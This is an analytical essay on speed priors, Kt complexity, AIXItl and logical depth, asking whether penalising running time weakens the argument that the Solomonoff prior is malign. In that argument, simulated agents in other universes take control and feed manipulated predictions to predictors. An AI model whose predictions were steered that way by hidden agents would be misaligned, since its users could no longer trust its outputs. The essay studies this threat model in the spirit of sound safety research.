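Schmidhuber objects that the universal prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. In *Speed Prior*, a Serious Science lecture, he argues that this matches neither people's intuitive idea of simplicity nor the data on a personal computer. Most of that data takes a few microseconds to generate, a few items take hours, and very few take days. He therefore proposed a prior under which all data that need more than t steps have a combined probability of about 1/t.

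A prior of this kind penalises a program that runs for 10^41 steps by about 136 bits, and one that runs for 10^120 steps by about 399 bits. Even the smaller penalty exceeds the estimated 128-bit length of a universe program.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) applies the same idea to whole universes. The Great Programmer of the 1997 paper now has limited computing resources and may be computing every universe only as a by-product of searching for something else. A search is less likely to be run the more computation it needs, so observers inside these universes should consider a history less probable in proportion to the computation it needs. This argument works only if such a programmer exists, whereas real predictors certainly have limited computing resources.

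### Kt cost and the two speed priors

Leonid Levin's measure of a computation's cost adds the program's length to the logarithm of its running time t:

Kt cost = |p| + log2(t).

A 200-bit program that runs for 10^41 steps has the same Kt value, 336 bits, as a 326-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps.

A speed prior lowers a program's weight in proportion to its running time. The version that Filan and colleagues proposed gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost, so the probability of a string x is

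Σ 2^−|p| / t, summing over all programs p that print x.

Schmidhuber's original version is, up to a constant factor,

Σ 2^−2|p| / t.

Length counts twice in Schmidhuber's version because it is based on a method that runs programs in phases. In phase i, a computer runs every program of up to i bits and gives a program of length |p| 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 5-bit program gets 32, and a 10-bit program gets one. Phase 11 starts from the beginning with twice as many steps for each program. A program that prints x does so in the first phase whose number is at least the program's Kt value, and again in every later phase.

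Each phase takes about twice as much computation as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives phase i a probability of 2^−i. Within a phase, each program p has its usual weight of 2^−|p|. A longer program therefore has less weight within a phase, and it also finishes in a later, less probable phase because it gets fewer steps.

Running programs in phases also computes every universe much faster than Schmidhuber's earlier method, which slowed a 128-bit program by a factor with about 10^38 digits. With phases, the factor is at most about 2^129, which has 39 digits.

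The earlier example with three programs that print 0101 shows how a speed prior changes a prediction. The universal prior gives a probability of 82 percent that the next bit is 0, mostly because of the 3-bit program 110. That program needs 10^41 steps to print five bits, while the other two need 40, so a speed prior penalises it by 131 bits more than the others, and it no longer has any noticeable influence. The remaining program that prints a 0 is one bit longer than the one that prints a 1. The probability of a 0 therefore falls to 1/3 under the prior of Filan and colleagues, and to 1/5 under Schmidhuber's, which counts the extra bit twice.

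Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less weight to speed, relative to program length, than the prior of Filan and colleagues. Making a program ten bits longer increases its probability under Filan and colleagues' prior if it then runs more than 1,000 times as fast, but under Schmidhuber's it has to run a million times as fast.

### The weight of a 200-bit universe program

The table applies both priors to a 200-bit universe program, using operation counts from the earlier sections and assuming one step per operation.

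| Steps | What the count includes | Time penalty | Universal prior | Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | Animal nervous systems | 136 bits | 2^−200 | 2^−336 | 2^−536 |
| 10^54 | Bits that sunlight could erase in a billion years | 179 bits | 2^−200 | 2^−379 | 2^−579 |
| 10^82 | All the Earth's atoms | 272 bits | 2^−200 | 2^−472 | 2^−672 |
| 10^120 | The observable universe | 399 bits | 2^−200 | 2^−599 | 2^−799 |
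| 10^1041 | Nervous systems, if one planet in 10^1000 succeeds | 3,458 bits | 2^−200 | 2^−3,658 | 2^−3,858 |

The additional 200 bits in the last column do not depend on running time, since a 200-bit program that finished in one step would lose them too. To find the effect of a long run, one should compare the universe program with a faster program under the same prior, rather than compare the universe program's weights under different priors.

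A speed prior also penalises a program for searching planet after planet until one produces intelligence. Under the universal prior, this search may add no bits. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, if one planet in 10^20 produces intelligence, the search adds 66 bits, as many as including the random bits that make the first planet succeed. Both methods add log2(1/p) bits, where p is the chance that a planet produces intelligence.

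Under Schmidhuber's prior, the penalty for searching is still 66 bits, but the penalty for choosing the random bits is at least 133, because they are part of the program's length. This applies to every random bit the program reads, whether or not it matters for evolution. If a universe's laws use a trillion random bits, Schmidhuber's prior penalises it by a trillion more bits than the universal prior does, even when no particular outcome is required. A program that generates its apparent randomness with a short formula avoids nearly all of this penalty.

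### How much probability slow programs can have

Filan and colleagues prove that the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Under their prior, every program p that prints such a string has a weight below 2^−|p|/t. If we count each string only at the point where it first becomes too slow to compute, none of these programs is the beginning of another, so the values of 2^−|p| add up to at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1/t.

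The bound is useful because it does not depend on the length or number of the programs. Strings that need more than 10^41 steps together have at most 10^−41 of the probability, even if billions of short universe programs output them.

However, the theorem covers only strings that every program computes slowly. It would not apply if evolved agents printed a string that some other program prints quickly. The same reasoning still limits how much the agents could contribute to that string's probability under the time-penalising prior. For any string x, the programs that take more than t steps contribute at most M(x)/t, where M(x) is the string's probability under the universal prior, so together they lose at least log2(t) bits relative to M(x).

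A further theorem, which Schmidhuber proved for the original speed prior and Filan and colleagues for theirs, compares programs as the data grow longer. Suppose that some program p prints the first n bits in at most f(n) steps, and consider all programs that take at least g(n) steps. Compared with the contribution of the programs that finish within f(n) steps, theirs is at most

2^|p| × f(n)/g(n).

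If g grows faster than f, this ratio falls to zero, and the slow programs stop affecting predictions. But the factor of 2^|p| can delay this for a very long time. If the fast program is 300 bits long and takes n steps, and the slow ones take n², the bound stays above 1 until the data are longer than 2^300 bits (about 2 × 10^90).

### Delays and slowdowns that never become negligible

The theorem about long data does not apply to every universe program. Suppose one takes 10^120 steps to reach its first output and then prints one bit every 1,000 steps. It takes 10^120 + 1,000n steps to print n bits, while a fast rival takes n. The ratio of their running times approaches 1,000 as n grows, so the universe program is not slower in the sense the theorem requires. Its penalty relative to the rival approaches about 10 bits instead of growing without limit.

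A more realistic program also needs a great many steps for each bit after it has started. In the count of the Earth's atoms, four billion years of chemistry take 1.7 × 10^82 steps, and each further femtosecond takes 1.3 × 10^50. If the program prints one bit per femtosecond and its rival prints one bit per step, their difference in running time costs the universe program the following number of bits:

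| Bits printed | Penalty relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 263 bits |
| 10^6 | 253 bits |
| 10^12 | 233 bits |
| 10^32 | 168 bits |
| No limit | 166 bits |

The penalty falls at first because the delay happens only once, while the rival's running time keeps growing. After about 10^32 bits the program has spent as long printing as it spent on evolution, and nearly all of the remaining penalty comes from the slowdown per bit, which neither grows nor disappears.

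The escape does little to help the evolved agents in practice. Someone who uses the prior to predict a trillion bits of data (about 125 gigabytes) would still penalise the agents' program by 233 bits relative to a rival of the same length.

It also works only for universes that take a constant amount of computation per printed bit. If the region the program must compute keeps expanding, each bit takes more steps than the last. Lloyd's count for the observable universe, for example, grows with the square of its age. If such a program prints at regular intervals, its running time eventually grows like n², and the theorem applies after all. This too would take a long time to matter, since the count would rise by only about 21 percent over the next 1.4 billion years.

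### Linear penalties and hard limits

The penalty is logarithmic because of a specific assumption about how computations end. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes the prior as a computer that starts with a very small budget of steps. Whenever the budget runs out, the computer tosses a coin. Heads doubles the budget and tails ends the run. Each doubling of the running time therefore needs one more head and costs one bit. (The computer also chooses each bit of the program with a coin toss, and then halves the budget, which is another way of making length count twice.)

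If the computer instead tossed its coin after every fixed number of steps, the penalty would be linear. A run twice as long would need twice as many heads, doubling its penalty in bits. Under a hard limit, programs that finish in time keep their full weight and all others have none. The next table compares the penalties, with a linear rate and a hard limit chosen only for illustration.

| Steps | Logarithmic penalty | One bit per 10^40 steps | Limit of 10^50 steps |
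|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 100 bits | Almost none | None |
| 10^41 | 136 bits | 10 bits | None |
| 10^54 | 179 bits | 10^14 bits | Excluded |
| 10^82 | 272 bits | 10^42 bits | Excluded |

A linear penalty works much like a hard limit. Below about 1.4 × 10^42 steps, the penalty in the table is milder than the logarithmic one, but by 10^54 steps it is so large that no difference in program length could make up for it. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the rate. Changing the rate from one bit per 10^40 steps to one per 10^80 would reduce the penalty for the Earth's atoms from 10^42 bits to 100.

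The logarithmic penalty needs no such choice. Filan and colleagues make a similar point when they compare their predictor, which covers every polynomial at once, with one that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk's predictor can itself run in polynomial time, but its user has to choose a particular polynomial in advance, and it may fail on data that take longer to compute.

### Hutter's AIXItl

The best-known design with a hard limit is Marcus Hutter's AIXItl. It is a computable version of AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a form of the universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how it works:

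- The designer chooses a maximum program length l and a maximum number of steps t per cycle. A cycle consists of one action and the observation that follows it.
- Before the first cycle, the agent goes through all mathematical proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the programs that provably never overstate the reward they expect.
- In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the one that claims the highest reward. A program that does not answer within t steps gets a rating of zero.

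One cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. To include a universe program of 128 bits that needs 10^82 steps in a single cycle, the agent would have to perform about 3 × 10^120 steps, slightly more than Lloyd's figure for all the matter in the observable universe. It would still need about 3 × 10^79 steps for a run of 10^41 steps.

The limit applies to each cycle separately, though, and programs continue their computations from one cycle to the next. A universe program could give a worthless answer with a rating of zero in every cycle and use its remaining steps to compute its universe. With 10^30 steps per cycle, it would perform 10^41 steps in 10^11 cycles, or about 3,200 years at one cycle per second. It would also need a proof that its later ratings were justified, and such a proof may not exist. A hard limit meant to exclude evolved agents should still apply to the total steps over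 all cycles.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also defines a time-limited prior that has no such loophole. It averages over all hypotheses whose programs are short enough and fast enough. It calculates each probability from the beginning, so the entire history of a universe has to fit within the time limit. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, time-limited priors are suitable for predicting sequences but not for choosing actions, which is why AIXItl compares claimed rewards instead.

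### A limit too low for evolved life

How low a limit has to be depends on which universes it should exclude. A program that computes the Earth's chemistry atom by atom needs about 10^82 steps, so any limit well below that excludes it. A limit below 10^41 steps excludes any program that does at least as much computation as the Earth's nervous systems did, even if it computes nothing of their surroundings.

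Evolving intelligence may take less computation in universes with simpler laws. Nobody has calculated a minimum for them, but Baum's estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth gives a rough one. A program needs at least one step per creature, so if evolution always takes as many creatures as it took here, a limit of 10^30 steps would rule out evolved intelligence under any laws. That limit is still about 2,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. On these assumptions, a predictor that ran on today's computers and computed every hypothesis in full could not include evolved agents.

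A high enough limit would bring them back. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* notes that AIXItl's behavior approaches AIXI's as its limits grow.

A penalty on memory instead of running time would add almost no penalty for the luck evolution needed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses a prior that restricts memory instead of time, for an agent designed to have no interest in gaining power over the outside world. A universe program needs enough memory to store the state of a planet, but it can reuse that memory for the next one. Computing 10^1000 planets in turn would therefore take hardly more memory than computing one, apart from a counter of about 3,322 bits.

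### Weaker guarantees and slower predictions

The guarantee for the prior of Filan and colleagues, which covers only distributions that a computer can estimate in polynomial time, also applies to data that involve chance. Suppose that someone who knows the true distribution would make L errors on average in the first n predictions. Someone who uses the prior instead makes at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

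additional errors on average, where D grows in proportion to log n. If L is 100,000 and D is 50, for example, that is about 4,570 additional errors. The universal prior satisfies the same formula with a D that stays below a fixed limit however long the data are.

Schmidhuber's prior has an even narrower guarantee. If the data are deterministic and some program prints them in polynomial time, the number of errors again grows in proportion to log n. But for data that involve chance, D can grow as fast as n because the prior penalises random bits twice, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspected that no better guarantee exists but left the question open.

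Speed priors are computable, unlike the universal prior, but they are extremely slow to compute. For each prior, Filan and colleagues give a method that gets as close as one likes to the right probability:

| Data | Time for Schmidhuber's prior | Time for the prior of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | Exponential in n | Doubly exponential in n |
| A string that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

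Both methods run the phases in order and stop when the remaining programs can no longer change the result much. Under Schmidhuber's prior, all phases after phase k together contribute at most 2^−k. A program can list a string's bits, so a 100-bit string has a probability of at least roughly 2^−200. A little over 200 phases are therefore enough, and they take more than 10^62 steps.

The prior of Filan and colleagues has better guarantees but is far harder to use, because it gives more weight to long programs that run fast. There are so many of these programs that the remainder after k phases might still be as large as 2/(k + 1). For a string of 100 bits, the method then needs about 10^30 phases, and the number of steps has about 4 × 10^29 digits.

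Whether better methods exist depends on an unsolved problem, which is whether a computer can efficiently estimate time-bounded complexity. The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies how this length falls as the step limit rises. A short universe program that needs 10^82 steps would appear as a sudden drop when the limit reached 10^82. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) shows that a computer that could estimate time-bounded complexity efficiently could also efficiently predict data that come from an efficient process. Such a computer could also distinguish pseudorandom numbers from truly random ones, which would break much of modern cryptography. Most cryptographers therefore expect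 that no efficient way to estimate time-bounded complexity exists.

### Small universes and Schmidhuber's predictions

Critics often complain that speed priors favor small, short-lived universes, while the universe we observe is enormous and old. Schmidhuber accepts this implication and uses it to make predictions about physics. His predictions assume that a deterministic program computes our universe and that the speed prior gives the probability of each candidate program.

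Schmidhuber's speed prior predicts that the universe will not become many times older than it is. The probability that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^−n, so it has at most about a one in 1,000 chance of reaching an age of 14 trillion years. This limit assumes that later moments take about as much computation as earlier ones, so it does not apply if the early universe was unusually hard to compute. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the prediction differs from mainstream physics and that nobody can verify it.

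The predicted end of the universe also depends on how one reads the prior. If a program needs twice as long to print twice as much data, its weight for the longer string is half its weight for the shorter one. Schmidhuber interprets the missing half as the chance that the data stop. If one instead rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1, as people often do with the universal prior, the prior no longer predicts an end.

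**Nothing in physics is truly random.** A fast pseudorandom generator should determine when a neutron decays, for example, and decays in widely separated places might follow a common pattern. Finding such a pattern would confirm the prediction, but failing to find one would not refute it, because the generator could be hard to recognize, just as the digits of π look random although a short program computes them.

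**Large-scale quantum computers will not work well.** Each additional two-state particle can double the work of an exact classical simulation, which adds one bit to the penalty. If a quantum computer with 10,000 such particles worked as quantum theory predicts, and no faster classical method could reproduce its results, the penalty would be around 10,000 bits, far more than the penalty for all the matter in Lloyd's estimate. In the lecture, Schmidhuber makes an exception for some machines that only simulate other quantum systems. This prediction is the easiest to test. A large quantum computer that broke codes as expected would be good evidence against a speed prior based on a classical machine.

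For universes without such exponential running times, the preference for small size is weaker than the complaint implies. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, reducing a computation from 10^120 steps to 10^82 lowers its penalty by 126 bits. A program that computed only the Earth in detail would gain weight only if its extra instructions took less than that, which is about 15 characters of text. Under Schmidhuber's prior, they would have to fit into seven characters. Even a reduction from 10^120 steps to 10^41 would offset no more than 32 characters. Code that recognizes animals and simplifies everything around them would almost certainly be longer. Under a logarithmic penalty, as under the universal prior, the universe programs with the most weight are therefore likely to apply the same simple laws everywhere, including where nothing evolves.

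## Comparing an evolved agent with one written directly into the program

A program could skip evolution by containing an intelligent agent from the start. It would need far fewer steps, but the agent's description would make it longer. Whether this increases the program's weight depends on the prior and on how many bits the agent takes.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, studied this tradeoff between program length and running time while looking for a measure of the complexity found in living things. Program length alone does not measure it, because random strings need the longest programs. Bennett proposed logical depth, which is roughly the running time of the fastest program that produces an object and is close to the shortest possible length.

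For an exact definition, Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, feeds coin flips to a reference machine. Let P(x) be the probability that the machine prints exactly x and halts, and let P_t(x) be the part of that probability that comes from programs that halt within t steps. The string x is t-deep with b bits of significance if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b.

At 20 bits of significance, fast programs supply less than a millionth of the string's probability. Bennett's later essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* expresses this in terms of length, saying that every program that prints the object quickly could be at least b bits shorter. Those extra bits are the coincidences one has to accept to believe that the object arose quickly.

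Suppose only two programs contribute to a string's probability. One is 200 bits long and takes 10^41 steps, while the other is 210 bits long and takes 1,000 steps. The fast program supplies one part in 1,025 of the probability. The string's depth is therefore about 10^41 steps at 10 bits of significance, but only 1,000 at 11 bits. Antunes and colleagues (2017) show that slight changes in the significance level can change an object's depth drastically, so a depth means little unless the significance level is also given.

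A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, since no program for them is much shorter than one that lists them. The second million digits of π might be deep, because the known short program has to compute the first million as well, but nobody has proved there is no shortcut.

### The slow-growth law

Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process involving chance can do so only with low probability. To prove the deterministic case, suppose a fast program of c bits converts x into y, and y is deep with s bits of significance.

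1. Any fast program for x, followed by the converter, is a fast program for y.
2. Because y is deep, some description of this combined program is at least s bits shorter than the program itself.
3. That description also determines the program for x, which therefore has a description about s − c bits shorter than itself.
4. This is true of every fast program for x, so x was already deep, with about s − c bits of significance.

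If the converter takes 50 bits and y is deep with 1,000 bits of significance, x must have been deep with about 950.

Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient. If one bacterium is added, its descendants soon fill the flask, but without it the same change would be extremely unlikely. The first bacterium already has the depth, and copying it adds very little. Writing an agent into a program is similar, because if the agent is deep, the text of any fast program that produces it must be deep too.

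The law is a theorem about strings and computations. It holds up to a polynomial change in running time and small corrections to the significance. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences by comparing probabilities instead of program lengths. Bennett calls the law only "putative" for physical systems, where "complexity" has no agreed definition.

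Bennett judges living things to be deep, but this is not part of the theorem. He considers both a fossil and a pull-tab from a beer can plausible only as products of long evolution. Age alone does not make an object deep. An old rock contains evidence of when it solidified, but a computer might reproduce its uneventful history quickly.

Nobody has proved that an organism is deep, which would require showing that no equally simple process could have produced it faster. An upper limit on depth is easier to establish, because a simulation of t steps is unlikely to produce anything much deeper than t. If the atom-by-atom approximation of the Earth reproduced human evolution, human DNA would probably be no deeper than about 10^82 steps, and it could be far shallower.

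Depth is also a property of a particular object, so even if the human genome is extremely deep, a different kind of mind might have a program that is both short and fast.

### The human genome and the break-even rule

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits, so writing the genome into a program adds about 6 × 10^9 raw bits. Suppose, generously, that this made evolution unnecessary and saved 10^41 steps. The universal prior ignores running time, so the saved steps would not offset any of the added length. Kt complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so under that measure they would offset at most 136 bits, a maximum reached only if the directly written agent needs a single step.

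The gap remains even after compression. Natural selection seems to maintain only about a tenth of the genome, which would be 6 × 10^8 bits. Baum estimated the useful information at 80 million bits. In the 1960s, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used a different method and reached a similar figure of 100 million bits, based on about 0.2 bits a year over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period.

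The genome may have a much shorter description that takes very long to run. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom formula. The shortest program for an organism in that world would compute the whole history and then point to the organism. This program would be very short, yet the organism would be about as deep as a real one. The figure of 6 × 10^9 bits is the length of a description that runs quickly, and we can infer little from it about the length of the shortest one.

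Let the evolved program have length L_E and take T_E steps, and let the direct program have length L_D and take T_D steps. The direct program has the lower Kt cost only if

L_D − L_E < log2(T_E / T_D).

If length and the logarithm of running time count equally, the direct program wins only if its extra length is less than the logarithm of the factor by which it shortens the run. The universal prior ignores running time, so under it the direct program wins only if it is shorter. Schmidhuber's speed prior counts length twice, so the extra length has to be less than half the logarithm.

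| Extra length of the direct program | Factor by which it must shorten the run |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 bits | 10^301 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 10^301,030 |
| 6 × 10^9 bits | About 10^1,800,000,000 |

A compressed agent that adds a million bits to the program loses to an evolved one by a wide margin under every estimate of evolution's computation. Even Lloyd's 10^120 operations for the observable universe would offset only 399 of those bits. The compressed agent could win only if intelligence were so improbable that evolving it took something like 10^300,000 planets.

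With 100 extra bits, the result depends on how many steps each agent takes. If evolution takes 10^41 steps, the direct agent has to finish in fewer than 8 × 10^10 steps, or 80 seconds at a billion steps per second. The next table assumes that the direct agent needs 10^24 steps, Cotra's figure for a human brain up to the age of 32.

| Steps in the evolved program | Bits recovered | Outcome with 100 extra bits |
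|---|---|---|
| 10^41 (nervous systems) | 56 | Evolved agent ahead by 44 bits |
| 10^82 (all the Earth's atoms) | 193 | Direct agent ahead by 93 bits |
| 10^120 (the observable universe) | 319 | Direct agent ahead by 219 bits |

The row for nervous systems is unrealistic for a universe program, which also has to compute the surroundings. If the universe has physics like ours, a direct agent whose program is only 100 bits longer would probably have the lower Kt, though the universal prior would still give it 2^100 times less weight. In a universe with much simpler laws, where evolution might take fewer steps, the evolved agent could have both the lower Kt and the greater prior weight.

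### Whether intelligence has a short program

A human genome may be a poor guide to the length of the shortest agent written directly into the program. Bennett points out that much of a genome's information consists of "frozen accidents", features that could just as well have evolved differently. He estimates that they take up at least several percent of the genome's coding capacity, or hundreds of millions of bits. A program that needs an intelligent agent, but not specifically a human, can leave these out. It could also include only a learning procedure instead of a finished mind.

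The brain is some evidence for such a procedure. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimates that a coarse description of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 250 million bits, and the appendix assumes that half of that difference concerns the brain. The genome is far too small to list the connections, so it must contain more general rules by which the brain grows and learns.

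These rules may be similar across the brain. In 2000 a team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing. The region developed small columns of cells that respond to particular orientations, arranged in a disorderly version of a map usually found in the visual part of the brain. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to flashes of light from different directions. The tests measured only crude vision, so they are weak evidence for one common learning rule.

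Language models are better evidence that a learning procedure can be short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a single Python file of about 200 lines that uses no outside machine-learning software (*microgpt demystifying llms*). It trains a tiny model with 4,192 adjustable numbers in about a minute on a laptop, and the model then invents plausible names. Karpathy writes in *microgpt* that everything else in a large language model is there for efficiency. Companies add further stages of training, but the models that now do difficult intellectual work use the same basic method.

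Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms, not from any single principle. People in all known cultures share specialized behaviors, such as particular features of language, and many of these depend on similar brain regions in everyone. These behaviors could still have a common origin. The appendix gives the example of comets, planets and stars, which move very differently but all follow one law of gravity. It supports looking for a simple algorithm, but expresses doubt that a program of up to a thousand lines could ever implement AI.

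Even a thousand-line program is very long for a prior. At 30 characters a line, it takes 240,000 bits, and microgpt's 200 lines take 48,000. If compression reduced microgpt to a quarter of that, or 12,000 bits, the program would have to shorten the run by a factor of about 10^3,600 to offset its length under Kt complexity. Even if Minsky's opponents are right that intelligence has a simple algorithm, the evolved agent could still have more weight. To compete, the direct agent needs an algorithm at most a few hundred bits longer than the universe program, unless evolution also needs extraordinary luck.

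A fair comparison would put equal effort into shortening both programs. The 48 bits allotted to the rule of the Game of Life come from programs that people competed to shorten, so it would be unfair to compare them with a learning procedure written as an ordinary Python file. Nobody knows how short that procedure could become with the same effort.

### Short procedures that take too long

General procedures with much shorter descriptions exist, but none of the known ones is practical. AIXI is impossible to compute, Chaitin's model of evolving programs needs an oracle, and AIXItl takes far too many steps.

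Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence generated by programs of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. The proof uses the same kind of sequence as Putnam's argument, and also shows that the program generating the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor that fails to learn it. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence generated by a program of little more than 1,000 bits. Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards.

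A short program can still learn almost everything that matters, if it has enough time. The theorem seems to rule out a short program for general intelligence only because it covers sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg also describes a fixed-length predictor that learns any sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. This includes practically any data that a real process could supply.

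Given n bits of data, Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, for a total of about 2^(2n+2) steps. After 67 bits of data, one prediction takes about 10^41 steps, the same number as in the evolution anchor. After 199 bits, it takes more than 10^120.

Such a search does not avoid simulating evolution. Once it has 272 bits of data, it runs each program of up to 272 bits for more than 10^82 steps. If a 200-bit program could compute the Earth's history atom by atom, the search would run that history too, along with a huge number of other programs. To beat evolution under Kt cost, a direct agent has to be both short and fast. Microgpt's method is fast and Legg's is short, but no known method is both short enough and fast enough.

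### Counting the data and the environment

A comparison of the two kinds of program should count the data or environment that the direct agent needs, which people usually leave out. Karpathy includes a dataset of documents in his list of what microgpt requires. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four letters per token and one bit per letter, a trillion tokens take about 4 × 10^12 bits, nearly 700 times as many as the raw genome.

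A program in the universal prior's sum can't get this text from an outside source, so it must either contain the text or compute a world in which somebody writes it. A world with writers usually requires evolution.

Legg's predictor has the same problem in a less obvious form. It receives the observed data as input, whereas a program in the sum has to print the data without being given them. Giving a learner a compressed copy of the data to decode turns it into such a program, but the bits of that copy count toward the program's length.

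A genome is also incomplete by itself. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) models an organism as stored information, such as DNA, together with the rules of biochemistry that determine what the information does. It measures the organism's adaptation by how well the two together describe an environment. A simulated human would need a cell to read the DNA and chemistry to fold the proteins, as well as food, air and other people. If the program took these from a simulated planet, it would have to describe that planet as well as the genome, and would save only the time needed to simulate the planet before humans appeared.

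Putting the missing information into the reference machine does not help. After a talk by Bennett, an audience member named Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses the H key. Bennett replied that the operating system counts as part of the program. If someone built the genome into the computer instead, the computer would no longer be simple, and program lengths on it could differ from those on an ordinary machine by as much as the information in the genome.

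A correct comparison starts both programs on the same machine with blank work tapes and counts every bit each one needs to print the same data. The universe program's laws and starting state already provide an environment, so the evolved agents need no further bits for one. An agent written directly into the program could avoid storing text if the program generated a world from a few simple rules and let the agent learn there. The rules and the learning procedure would together have to fit into the few hundred bits available, and the world would have to be rich enough to teach general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt tried and failed to specify the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, which suggests that no one knows much about whether this is possible.

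## Judging whether running time weakens the argument about simulated agents

A running-time penalty weakens Christiano's argument only if it lowers the weight of the agents' program more than the weight of other programs that print the same data. The most obvious alternative is a program that computes our own universe, and that program also has to simulate evolution.

### The camera program

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record next. One program that could do this computes our universe from its beginning, finds the camera and prints its recording. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu lists similar competing programs for predicting what a person will type. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu thinks the universe is probably simpler to specify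 than the Earth, because it began in a simpler state, but that the procedure for finding the typing inside it is very complicated.

People had to evolve before they could build cameras, so the camera program can't skip evolution, and a logarithmic penalty also applies to it. The table shows how the penalty changes the agents' position for different running times. The fast predictor in the last column finds patterns in the data without computing any universe, and its figure of 10^30 steps is only illustrative.

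| Steps in the agents' program | Against the camera program (10^120 steps) | Against a fast predictor (10^30 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^82 | Agents gain 126 bits | Agents lose 173 bits |
| 10^120 | No change | Agents lose 299 bits |
| 10^140 | Agents lose 66 bits | Agents lose 365 bits |

A penalty on running time could even help the agents compete with the camera program. Quantum simulations are so slow on a classical reference machine that a speed prior might give almost no weight to a program that simulates our physics exactly. Agents in a universe with classical laws would avoid that penalty if they could predict the camera with an approximation.

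Fast predictors benefit most from the penalty, but they must also be short and accurate. A predictor that gives the data a probability 2^k times lower than its rival does loses k bits. The fast predictor beats a universe program that takes 10^120 steps only if its extra length and its loss of accuracy total less than 299 bits. Noise that no program can predict adds the same number of bits to every program's total, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

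Over a million bytes of data, this allows the fast predictor only one extra bit of loss for every 27,000 bits, even if its program is as short as the rival's. If it lost one extra bit in every 1,000, it would fall behind after about 37 kilobytes. A logarithmic penalty therefore strongly favors fast predictors when there is little data, but a small, persistent difference in accuracy soon outweighs it.

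### The agents' work after they evolve

After they evolve, the agents still have to gain control of part of their universe, work out its laws, find civilizations that use the prior and predict those civilizations' data. Xu suggests that all this could take so long that a speed prior might shrink the agents' share of the weight. However, a universe with unusually fast agents might still dominate.

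A universe program computes every particle at every step, whether the particle is part of a rock or a computer. The agents' calculations therefore lengthen the run only because the universe has to keep going until they finish. If the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, as in Lloyd's estimate, waiting until the universe is twice as old adds 2 bits. Waiting until it is 100 times as old adds 13 bits, and waiting until it is a million times as old adds 40.

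The agents can do only a limited amount of useful computation in that time. A human brain contains about 1.4 × 10^26 atoms, so a program that updates each atom once per femtosecond needs about 1.4 × 10^41 steps to compute one second of the brain's activity. By Cotra's figure, the brain performs about 10^15 operations in that second, so each useful operation takes the program about 1.4 × 10^26 steps.

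If the agents turned a planet like the Earth into computers as efficient as brains, these could perform about 10^56 operations in four billion years. That is far more than the 10^41 performed by animal nervous systems, but far less than the 10^82 needed to repeat the Earth's history atom by atom. An exact repetition would take about 10^26 times as long. This would add only 87 bits to the penalty, but no planet stays habitable that long, so the agents would have to use much more matter or find approximations.

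The agents also have to deliver their predictions on time. If the program prints the state of one cell at every time step, they can't work out each prediction as it comes due. Xu answers that they could finish the calculations first, store the predictions and broadcast them later. In some universes, physics might not allow anyone to change a cell at will at every time step, and agents there would use the simplest channel they could control. Reading a cell only once every 10^12 time steps adds little to the program's length, but a speed prior would penalize it by up to 40 bits in the long run.

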